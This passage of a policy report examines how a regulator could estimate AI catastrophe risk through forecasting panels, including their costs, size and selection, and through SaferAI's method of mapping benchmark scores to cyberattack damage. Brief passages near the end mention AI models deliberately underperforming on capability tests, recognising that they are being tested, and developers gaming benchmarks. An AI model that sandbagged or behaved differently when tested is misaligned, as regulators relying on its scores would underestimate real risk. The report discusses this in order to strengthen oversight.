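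Some conflicts develop because the panel is permanent. OpenAI had six models in METR's log over about nine months, so a regular panelist might read several reports a year from the same company and come to trust or distrust it more than the latest evidence justifies. Panelists would also learn the secrets of competing developers, who might want to hire them. The contract could require a waiting period before a panelist takes such a job, though that would deter some specialists. Rotating which developers each panelist reviews is easier, provided the panel is big enough.

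The regulator therefore needs spare members. If 40% of the panel left within nine months, as could have happened with LEAP's experts, and conflicts ruled out a fifth of the rest for each release, the regulator would need to start with about 83 people to keep 40 available.

### A year of releases

The example regulator might contract 80 people and call on 40 at a time. Suppose it pays each of the 80 a retainer of $1,000 a year and spends another $40,000 a year on recruiting, contracts and the platform, for a total of $120,000. The hypothetical panel's fixed cost per estimate then falls from $80,000 to $40,000, which covers questions, briefing and analysis. With $40,000 in pay and $10,000 in prizes, each release costs $90,000. Twenty releases in a year would cost $1.92 million, including the $120,000, compared with $2.6 million for 20 separate panels.

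Grouping releases into monthly waves would save more, because participants could read the shared background once. If releases came at random times, about ten months of the year would have at least one. The total would then fall to about $1.41 million, assuming a second release in the same wave adds only six hours per person and $15,000 in organising costs.

But monthly waves would miss most of the deadlines. A release that arrives just after a wave opens has to wait for the next one:

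Longest turnaround = time between waves + length of a wave

With waves opening every 30 days and each taking 25 days, the longest turnaround is 55 days. Only releases that arrive in the last five days before a wave opens, about one in six, would get their figure within 30 days.

Fortnightly waves can meet the limit if participants skip discussion and revision, as they do in LEAP. Briefing takes one day, estimates seven, aggregation two and review five, for a total of 15 days. With a wait of up to 14 days, the longest turnaround is 29 days. About 14 fortnights a year would have a release. The table assumes that, without discussion, each person works six hours on the first release in a wave and four on each additional one.

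| Arrangement | Panels or waves a year | Yearly cost | Average hours per person a year | Longest turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New panel for each release | 20 | $2.60 million | 10 | 42 days |
| Standing panel, called for each release | 20 | $1.92 million | 100 | 25 days |
| Standing panel, monthly waves | 10 | $1.41 million | 80 | 55 days |
| Standing panel, fortnightly waves without discussion | 14 | $1.34 million | 54 | 29 days |

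Fortnightly waves are cheaper than monthly ones only because they leave out discussion, so other panellists would not catch a mistake like the starfish density of 60. The organiser could partly make up for this by asking anyone who gives an extreme answer to confirm it. Calling the panel separately for each release costs about $580,000 more a year, but it keeps the discussion and still meets the deadline if the regulator has enough facilitators when releases come close together.

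Experts' time may be harder to secure than the money to pay for it. LEAP asks its experts for about nine hours a year, and even the least demanding arrangement here would take six times as much, so the regulator's panel may not retain experts as well as LEAP does. The regulator might also have to pay more than $100 an hour. At the $227 an hour that LEAP's experts effectively earn, fortnightly waves would cost about $1.89 million a year.

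## Using fewer forecasters

Before using fewer forecasters, a regulator should know how accurate a large panel has been. By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

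Both groups did badly on AI. The table gives the probability each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

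Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than a single event with a 10% probability, although progress on one benchmark tends to accompany progress on the others. For climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Superforecasters may simply have expected less technological change than experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

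XPT was large enough for individual mistakes to cancel out. It still underestimated AI progress, because most of its participants made the same mistake.

### Why extra people soon stop helping

Suppose that all forecasters share a bias *b*, and that each also has an individual error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. Any two people's individual errors have a correlation of *r*, because people read the same reports and talk to each other. If an organiser averages *n* forecasts, the bias stays as it was. The variance of the rest comes from *n* individual terms and *n*(*n* − 1) pairs:

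Variance of the average = [*n*s² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*s²] / *n*² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error:

Expected squared error = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the term containing *n* shrinks as the panel grows. For small probabilities, it makes sense to measure errors in powers of ten, so that 0.1% is as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%. A bias of 0.5 then means the whole group is off by a factor of about three in the same direction, and *s* = 1 means individuals typically miss by another factor of ten. The table uses these two values only as illustrations.

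| Forecasters | Expected squared error if r = 0.4 | Expected squared error if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.770 | 0.530 |
| 10 | 0.710 | 0.440 |
| 40 | 0.665 | 0.373 |
| 169 | 0.654 | 0.355 |
| Unlimited | 0.650 | 0.350 |

Cutting XPT's 169 people to 10 would raise the expected squared error by about 9% if *r* is 0.4 and by about 24% if it is 0.1. The typical miss would grow from a factor of 6.4 to 7.0 in the first case, and from 3.9 to 4.6 in the second. Averaging the forecasts of ten equally skilled people removes 90% of the error that averaging can remove, and averaging 40 removes 97.5%, whatever the values of *b*, *s* and *r*.

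Halving the shared bias would reduce the expected error more than adding any number of forecasters. With *b* at 0.25, a panel of ten would have an expected squared error of about 0.52 or 0.25, depending on the column, and both figures are below the bottom row of the table. Nobody knows the size or even the direction of the bias in forecasts of AI catastrophe. For forecasts of AI capability, XPT suggests that giving participants a trend line before they start, and asking them to explain any departure from it, would be an inexpensive remedy.

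The choice of people also affects *r*. Suppose ten specialists from the same few laboratories have individual errors of 0.8 with a correlation of 0.6, while ten people from different fields have larger errors of 1.0 with a correlation of 0.2. Leaving bias aside, the expected squared error is 0.41 for the specialists' average and 0.28 for the mixed group's. A regulator with ten places to fill should therefore avoid giving several of them to close colleagues.

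Larger groups can do worse if they vote instead of averaging their estimates. An announcement from the Santa Fe Institute describes work by Mirta Galesic and colleagues on either-or decisions, such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. Groups of about five to seven randomly chosen people were likely to do better than larger ones. This can happen, for example, on hard questions that most people get wrong, because a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer by majority. A regulator could have this problem if it asks its panel to vote on whether a model is safe enough, but it can mostly avoid it by asking for probabilities instead.

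### What the data say about size

In Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon examined 626 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The questions had all resolved within a year, and he used the combined forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a fall of 0.012 in the Brier score, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.026 to a rise of 0.002. Questions with 2 to 7 forecasters had an average score of 0.196, and those with 128 to 181 had 0.150.

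Popular questions may be easier, so Dillon also followed 163 questions as they gained participants. The average score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adding forecasters, because later forecasters had seen more news. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30.

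Goldstein, McAfee and Suri found a similar result on a much larger scale in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, which studied fantasy football. Each participant manages an imaginary team of real footballers and names one as captain every week. The captain earns double points, so the choice is a kind of forecast of who will play best. Copying a random manager's captain all season earned 212 points on average. Choosing the most popular captain among all 61,635 managers earned about 280, and the most popular choice among 30 random managers was enough to match that.

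A model of geopolitical forecasts helps explain why a few people can be enough. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed a tournament sponsored by US intelligence, with between 87 and 191 questions in each comparison. They separated forecasters' errors into bias, a consistent tendency to put probabilities too high or too low; missing information, what they would have needed to know to predict perfectly; and noise, variation in their forecasts unrelated to the outcome. They estimated that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about 50%, and that removing bias and supplying the missing information would each cut it by about 25%.

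*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), a follow-up by the same team, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. The main benefit of a large panel is therefore less noise, which can also be achieved in other ways.

An organiser can use fewer forecasters by recruiting superforecasters. Thirty days before the questions resolved, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone, and more than half of that gap came from lower noise. On the model's scale, the variance of their noise was 0.28, against 1.02 for the untrained group. If the untrained forecasters' noise were independent, an organiser would need to average about four of their forecasts to match one superforecaster on this measure. Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from working in teams, since trained teams of ordinary forecasters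 scored 0.14. Training alone helped less but was very cheap. People who completed a tutorial on probability scored 0.19, compared with 0.21 for those who hadn't.

These questions were about events a month away, and forecasters had plenty of news to follow. Forecasts of catastrophe may contain more bias and less noise, which would reduce the advantage of both superforecasters and large panels.

### Choosing the best people

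If some forecasters are reliably better than others, a small group of the best ones could beat the whole panel. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) tested this on two sets of data. One had 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, made by nearly 1,400 people in laboratory studies. The other had about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The study ranked people by past accuracy, averaged the estimates of the top two to ten, and compared the result with the average of everyone's estimates. The table shows each method's error as a share of the average individual's error, so lower is better.

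| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best person on the latest result | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small group chosen on the latest result | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small groups did about as well as the full group, and sometimes a little better, but relying on the single best person was consistently worse. For example, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. In the next six months he ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation. A regulator that hires last year's most accurate forecaster may also find that person less accurate this year.

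Small groups needed fewer members when the researchers knew more about each person's past results. In the laboratory data, a group chosen on one previous result needed five members to match the full crowd and never beat it. A group chosen on its members' whole records matched the crowd with two members and beat it with seven. Among the economists, groups of three to six beat the average of everyone, but only by about 5%.

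Goldstein and colleagues found a bigger benefit from selection. They predicted each football manager's skill from earlier seasons, then let the best-ranked managers vote on a captain. Every group of the top 10,000 or fewer earned more than 300 points, compared with 280 for the whole crowd, although 93% of those 10,000 managers earned less than that individually. The smallest groups' results varied widely as members were added one at a time.

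Good past scores can be a poor guide to which forecasters to keep. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 1,233 volunteers who forecast 104 current events. They kept the 420 who had answered at least ten questions and measured how much better or worse the group's average would have been without each person. Using only people who had improved the average, and giving more weight to those who improved it most, reduced the gap between the group's score and a perfect score by 28%. Weighting all 420 by their past scores widened the gap by 39%. A high score may show only that someone answered easy questions, on which nearly everyone scores well. Measuring each person's effect on the average favors people who are right when most of the group is wrong.

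In a second study, of European inflation forecasts, Budescu and Chen got their best result with a selected group of six people, whose shortfall was 11% smaller than that of the simple average of all forecasters. Selected groups of fewer than three did worse than the full group. Six was identified as the best size only in hindsight, so a regulator should expect a somewhat smaller improvement.

Selection worked less well on Metaculus. In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee compared the combined forecast of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the highest reputations on each question with the full crowd's. The selected groups never clearly beat the crowd, and the top five always did worse than everyone else combined. Part of the reason may be that forecasts on Metaculus can be months old, which hurts a small group more because fewer of its members have updated recently.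 That would matter less on a panel where everyone forecasts in the same week. The site's reputation score also depends partly on how much people participate, so the forecasters with the highest scores may not be the most accurate.

Together, these results support using about six to ten forecasters if the organiser can identify good ones. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a 2024 comparison of prediction markets and polls, also recommends small, select crowds. It found the two methods equally good at identifying elite forecasters, so a regulator could find its best panelists with polls, without setting up a market.

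### Whether a track record exists for AI risk

All these methods need many past forecasts with known answers. The football model used up to five earlier seasons. Budescu and Chen required ten answered questions per person, to reduce the chance of rewarding luck. XPT's four surprising AI results would be too few even for someone who forecast all of them, and there are no outcomes for AI catastrophes.

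Records on other subjects may not be a good substitute. In the European data, 41% of the professional forecasters improved the group's forecasts for either inflation or growth but not both, and only 27% improved both. If skill carries over so poorly between two parts of the same economy, an organiser can't assume that someone good at predicting benchmark scores will also be good at predicting biological attacks. Selection also can't help much when nobody in the group knows the answer. For growth, even the selected forecasters did worse than someone who gave every possible range the same probability.

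In XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' accuracy on resolved short-run questions and their forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. Choosing the most accurate participants would therefore not have moved the risk estimate predictably up or down. This is mildly reassuring for a regulator worried that selection will bias the result, but it also means that regulators can't use accuracy so far to tell which side is right about the risk.

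Selecting people by how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, which XPT rewarded on its long-run questions, can greatly change a panel's answer. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared the top fifth on this measure with everyone else. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the median among the five AI experts in the top fifth was 0.24%. Those five may have had better judgement, or they may just have been better at guessing what superforecasters thought. A regulator should not use this measure to choose its roster until it is known which explanation is right, and that will take a long time.

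The regulator could start building a more relevant record now. If each member of a standing panel answered 20 short-run questions about AI a year, at 15 minutes each, this would take five hours and cost $500 a person at $100 an hour. After a year, each member would have twice as many answers as Budescu and Chen's minimum, provided the questions resolved quickly. The regulator could use these answers to drop people who are careless or consistently overconfident, but not to judge whose estimate of a rare catastrophe is best.

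### Who holds the majority

In a small panel, the mix of people can matter more than the number. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts in the XPT. In the table, extinction includes any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
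|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

If a five-person panel has three superforecasters and two AI experts, and each gives their own group's median probability of extinction by 2100, the panel's median is 0.38%. Replacing one superforecaster with an expert raises it to 3%, an eightfold increase with no new evidence. The effect would be less clear-cut on a real panel, since people within each group also disagree. But regulators usually ask about the next year or two, and the two groups differ most on the nearest dates.

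Choosing people at random doesn't solve this. If an organiser drew five names from the 88 superforecasters and 29 of the AI experts, about one roster in ten would have an expert majority. If the example regulator drew a new roster for each of the 20 releases it assesses a year, about two would have an expert majority. The two models assessed by those rosters might look several times as dangerous as the others only because of who assessed them, and their developers could reasonably object.

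The simplest remedy is a fixed quota for every release, such as five superforecasters and five domain experts, with substitutes from the same group if someone has a conflict of interest or falls ill. A quota makes releases comparable, but the combined median can still be misleading. If the two middle forecasts are 0.38% and 3%, the median is 1.69%, which perhaps nobody on the panel believes. The mean would also be misleading, because the highest forecasts would largely determine it.

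Publishing a separate median for each group is better. Before it sees any forecasts, the regulator has to decide what it will do if the experts' median is above its threshold for action and the superforecasters' is below. It might require extra safeguards whenever either group's median exceeds the threshold, or it might commission a larger panel.

Separate figures are less reliable because each one rests on only five people. With the individual errors assumed earlier, chance differences in who is on the roster would typically change a five-person average by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7. With 20 people in each group, the factor would be about 1.5, which is probably the best argument for keeping a roster of 40. A regulator with only ten people should not conclude much from one model's estimate being twice another's, unless mostly the same people assessed both.

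The organiser should also publish the spread of forecasts. It can list all ten without names, which gives readers more information than a median and a range. With so few forecasters, though, a developer might guess who gave the highest figure, especially if the written reasons reveal someone's specialism. The organiser could publish the numbers and the reasons separately, and give the regulator a version that links them.

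### What the example regulator would save

Ten people working 15 hours each at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $15,000 a release, or $300,000 a year for 20 releases. The 40-person roster, at ten hours each, costs $800,000 a year in pay. By the formula above, the smaller roster would raise the expected squared error by 7% to 18%. The extra five hours per person might offset some of that increase, but none of the studies here compared adding people with giving each person more time.

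If the same ten people forecast every release, each would work 300 hours a year, or seven and a half full working weeks. That is about 33 times the time expected of LEAP's experts, and few specialists with another job would agree to it. The regulator could instead keep 30 people under contract and call on ten at a time. The table otherwise uses the same costs as the standing panel described earlier.

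| Arrangement | People under contract | Pay per release | Total yearly cost | Average hours per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people called for each release | 80 | $40,000 | $1.92 million | 100 |
| Same 10 people every time | 10 | $15,000 | $1.35 million | 300 |
| 10 people called for each release | 30 | $15,000 | $1.37 million | 100 |

Calling on ten people from a pool of 30 costs $20,000 a year more than using the same ten, and requires no more work from each member than the 40-person arrangement. The organiser could keep estimates comparable by replacing three or four people at a time, so that most of the roster has also assessed the previous model. The total cost falls by 29%, compared with 63% for pay, because the fixed costs remain. Adding AI forecasters would cost little, but they too may share the group's mistakes.

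A small roster could also save some time. Ten people can schedule a video call much more easily than 40 can, and one XPT participant thought even a dozen were too many for a useful discussion. If two days of calls replaced the week of written discussion, turnaround would fall from 25 days to 20. The regulator would have ten days to spare if two developers released models in the same week, or if a specialist dropped out and the organiser had to brief a substitute.

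## Reusing one set of expert estimates for many models

Even a ten-person roster has to make new forecasts for every model release. A regulator could instead ask experts once how a risk would change as AI models became more capable, then use each new model's test scores to look up an estimate. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed a detailed version of this idea, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides into six steps.

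### From a scenario to a damage estimate

Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the team kept a few that were plausible, mostly common in the past, and likely to get worse with AI.

The second step is to build a risk model for each scenario by splitting it into quantities that experts can estimate. For a cyberattack, the team uses four:

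Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through several stages in turn, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage. Experts estimate each of these chances assuming that the attacker has passed the stage before.

In the third step, analysts use past incidents to estimate what every quantity would be without AI, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test this review, the team altered three of the 12 probabilities in one risk model and warned the reviewer that some might be false. He objected to all three, though he called one of them, which the team had raised from 70% to 90%, only "a little high". This is weak evidence that the review catches errors, because the test had only one reviewer and he had been warned.

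*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The starting figures include a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading to other machines and 80% of carrying out the final encryption. If an attack could fail only at those five stages, it would succeed about 11% of the time.

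Now suppose AI raises the first chance to 75% and the second to 60%. The table combines these increases with made-up changes in the other three quantities.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 220 | 1.1 |
| Attempts per group a year | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Chance of success | 10.9% | 16.4% | 1.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
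| Expected yearly damage | $109 million | $258 million | 2.4 |

No single quantity rises by more than half, but expected damage more than doubles. Someone asked for the total directly could easily miss this.

### What the experts are asked

The fourth step is to choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for each quantity. Benchmarks are cheap to run on every new model. Murray and colleagues also considered uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, but these are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. The team wanted benchmarks on which the best models still scored well below the maximum, with tasks that resemble real attacks and that analysts can rank by difficulty.

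In the fifth step, experts look at one benchmark task and estimate a given quantity, assuming that this is the hardest task an AI model can solve and that the attackers have full access to that model. "Can solve" means that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten, also solves the easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. Experts are supposed to think about what else such a model could do, since attackers won't be solving benchmark tasks. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, using the IDEA protocol.

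The five answers are points on a curve, and analysts can estimate the values in between. The simplest way is to draw a straight line between neighbouring points:

Value = lower value + (new level − lower level) / (upper level − lower level) × (upper value − lower value)

Suppose experts put the chance of getting in at 65% if the hardest task a model can solve is the 11th easiest in the benchmark, and at 75% if it is the 24th easiest. For a new model whose hardest solvable task is the 20th easiest, linear interpolation gives 65% + 9/13 × 10 percentage points, or about 72%.

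The last step is to combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the yearly damage. All the values in a run come from the same expert because someone who expects AI to help a lot at one stage may expect the same at others. The results of many runs form a distribution, from which the regulator can read the chance that yearly damage from the scenario exceeds, say, $1 billion.

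### How much work it takes

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried the question on a small scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They held a two-hour online workshop about a single stage of an attack, in which criminals create and deploy malware. They invited 20 specialists and offered each $200. Eleven accepted and seven stayed to the end, but the organisers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

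The experts had 15 minutes for each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. They spent half the time reading and estimating alone, five minutes in discussion and the rest revising. The organisers gave them a starting figure of 25% for success without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Some experts said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had led them to give a higher number each time. A regulator could show the tasks in random order at no extra cost.

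A complete risk model takes far more work. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels, giving four numbers for each estimate (a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence) along with written reasons. Over two rounds, that came to 100 estimates and 400 numbers per person. At ten minutes per estimate, this would take almost 17 hours, not counting the reading or the discussion between rounds. The team had already reduced the work somewhat by leaving out stages that attackers pass at least 85% of the time without AI.

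Murray and colleagues estimate that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the subject of the risk. The cyber study gives a longer estimate of weeks or months. Its team used human experts for only one of nine scenarios and LLM-simulated experts (language models prompted to answer as specialists would) for the other eight.

Long questionnaires also lead to careless answers. One of the nine experts gave a figure that was a third of the starting value they were shown, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. When the regulator reuses the answers, a mistake like this affects every estimate until someone notices, rather than just the estimate for one release.

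### What the example regulator would save

Suppose the example regulator needs 12 risk models, covering cyberattacks, biological attacks and other dangers. If one group of experts takes a month to make the estimates for each risk model, estimating all 12 once takes 12 group-months. Making new estimates for each of 20 AI model releases would take 240 group-months.

Assume that each group has nine experts, who work 40 hours each at $100 an hour, and that organising the work and researching the starting figures costs another $40,000. One risk model then costs $76,000. Assume also that analysts spend $15,000 per release turning test scores into a figure and checking it.

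| How often the regulator asks experts | Group-months a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once for each of 12 risk models | 12 | $1.21 million |
| Once, then again for three of the 12 | 15 | $1.44 million |
| Twice for all 12 | 24 | $2.12 million |
| For all 12 at every release | 240 | $18.54 million |

The last row overstates the advantage of reuse, because nobody would order 240 elicitations of this size. The realistic alternative is a panel that answers a few direct questions about each release. Under the earlier assumptions, that costs $1.92 million a year with 40 people per release, or $1.37 million with ten. Reuse is a little cheaper than the small panel if the curves last all year, but more expensive than either panel if they last only six months.

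The bigger advantage of reusing estimates is speed. If independent testing takes two weeks, looking up the estimates takes two days and the review takes five, the regulator has its figure on day 21. It also doesn't have to divide the same experts' time between models released together.

But the regulator needs the curves first. One group would need a year to produce all 12, and the first might be out of date before the last was finished. Four groups, with 36 experts in total, could produce them in three months. At the acceptance rate in the cyber study, the regulator would have to approach about 170 people to recruit that many.

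### Turning a score into a level

The look-up takes some judgement, because a model's score can fall between the tasks for which experts gave estimates. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted, or about 20. Murray and colleagues treated these as the 20 easiest of the full set of 42. The human experts had given estimates for the 11th and 24th easiest tasks but none in between, so the team used their figures for the 11th. In the example above, rounding down like this would give a 65% chance of getting in instead of 72%, and similar gaps at several stages would multiply together.

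AI models also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, the best system the team knew of solved the tasks the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved just two of those, plus three much harder ones.

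The team then used the human experts' figures for a task ranked 13th in its explanation but 16th in its table. If the table is right, that task was above the cut-off, and the next one down was ranked 3rd. A regulator should have a second analyst repeat each conversion, and should also publish the figures for the levels on either side.

### How long the curves stay useful

Benchmarks don't stay hard for long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% seven months later. If scores had kept rising at that rate, a model would have solved every task by about the end of April 2026. After that, every new model would get the top score, and the curve would give the same figure for all of them, however much they differed.

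One set of estimates can cover some improvement in AI models, because experts answer questions about models that don't exist yet. In the malware workshop, the best models of the time could reliably solve puzzles that had taken the fastest human team up to about half an hour. The hardest puzzle in the study had taken 5.5 hours, roughly ten times as long. If the length of the puzzles that models can solve grew like METR's time horizons, which double every 3.6 months, the curve would cover new models for about a year.

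Leaving that much room is harder today. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a curve meant to last a year would need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Few benchmarks are likely to contain such tasks, so experts would have to imagine them. Their estimates would probably vary even more than in the cyber study, where experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the size of the damage as tasks got harder.

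Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report also worried about saturated benchmarks, developers gaming benchmarks, and AI models recognising that they are being tested. They wanted benchmarks built for particular risk scenarios and welcomed more open-ended tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. The workshop isn't a fully independent check on SaferAI's method, since four of the paper's 11 authors work at SaferAI.

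Attackers and defenders change too. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it, so a risk model with an encryption stage describes the group less well every year. The team left out new defences, arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders do and that others can add defences later. That may be reasonable for small companies with little security, but much less so for a bank. The workshop discussed a rival design that includes defences from the start, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. However, the number of probabilities experts have to supply can grow exponentially as the diagram gets more complicated.

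### What the figure leaves out

Nine scenarios out of 560 combinations can't cover every possibility. Murray and colleagues admit that they favoured familiar kinds of attack, but say new kinds will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems fair for ordinary cybercrime, though the 12-month limit is a reason not to use the same scenarios for much longer than a year. The argument is less reassuring for catastrophes, because an unprecedented attack may be what the regulator is worried about. Workshop participants thought many current methods in effect give lower bounds on total risk. A lower bound can help a regulator compare safeguards, but it can't establish that a model is safe enough to release.

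The team also acknowledges that its method probably underestimates rare, very large losses. Experts give a range for the average damage, and an average can hide a small chance of disaster. The team recommends modelling such extremes separately. A regulator that uses SB 53's threshold of harm would need to do this, because an expected yearly loss doesn't show how likely any single event is to cross that threshold.

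A more basic objection is that test scores may be weak evidence about real attacks. In the malware workshop, Murray and colleagues split participants into two groups, which saw the same material but reached different conclusions. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, final estimates in one group ranged from 55% to 60%, while both people who answered in the other group said 33%. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles and that using a language model well is itself a rare skill. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the disagreement, and called for tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

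The ransomware experts had similar doubts. Some pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. For example, the group LockBit asked new partners to deposit one bitcoin. Many found it hard to judge from a coding benchmark whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom. Hacking test scores can't settle such questions, so the regulator might do better to ask experts about them directly.

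One wrong score can also distort all the curves. If testers don't try hard enough to bring out an AI model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every risk model that uses the score will produce too low an estimate. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the result more than any other quantity. The regulator should therefore have someone other than the developer run the tests.

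Finally, the curves assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities because, the team says, determined attackers can still get around most safeguards. The team suggests multiplying the figures by the chance of getting around safeguards once these improve. Without that adjustment, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 would get identical figures despite Fable's stronger safeguards.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage and think the results are more useful for setting priorities. The example regulator could follow this advice by using the curves to choose which releases need a full panel. Sending four of the 20 releases to a 40-person roster from a standing panel would bring the total to about $1.69 million a year, compared with $1.92 million for sending all 20.

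### When to ask the experts again

Participants in the 2026 workshop didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but Jackson and colleagues report general agreement that new evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule isn't enough. They suggest recording the assumption behind each quantity, with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that whoever maintains the risk model can see which assumptions a piece of news affects. The table turns their triggers for updating and the weaknesses above into rules a regulator could adopt.

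| Sign | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A model reaches the second-highest level on a curve | Add harder tasks and extend every curve that uses the benchmark |
| A model solves hard tasks but fails many easier ones | Put that release to a panel and check the difficulty ranking |
| Attackers use a method that no scenario covers | Build a new risk model |
| Defenders widely adopt a new protection | Ask again about the stages it affects |
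| An uplift study disagrees with a curve | Ask again about that quantity |
| Recorded harm differs greatly from the prediction | Review the whole risk model |

The first rule uses the second-highest level because a new elicitation can take a month or more, and the next release may reach the highest level before the elicitation is finished. The last rule is harder to apply. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, Murray and colleagues would take that as strong evidence against the risk model. But AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time, so a rise or fall in losses is difficult to attribute to one level of capability. For catastrophes, there may be no losses to compare.

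A regulator should probably also set a maximum age of one year for the estimates, in case nobody notices signs that they are out of date. Most updates can be small. If a new protection affects only one stage of an attack, each expert has to give five estimates per round instead of 50, and a standing panel could do that in a single survey.

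## Using AI systems to forecast or to help forecasters

Even a small update to a risk model takes time from specialists who are hard to recruit. An AI forecasting system can answer a question far faster than a panel, and by late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary short-run questions. A regulator could use one as a research aid for its panellists, as an extra panellist, or in place of the panel.

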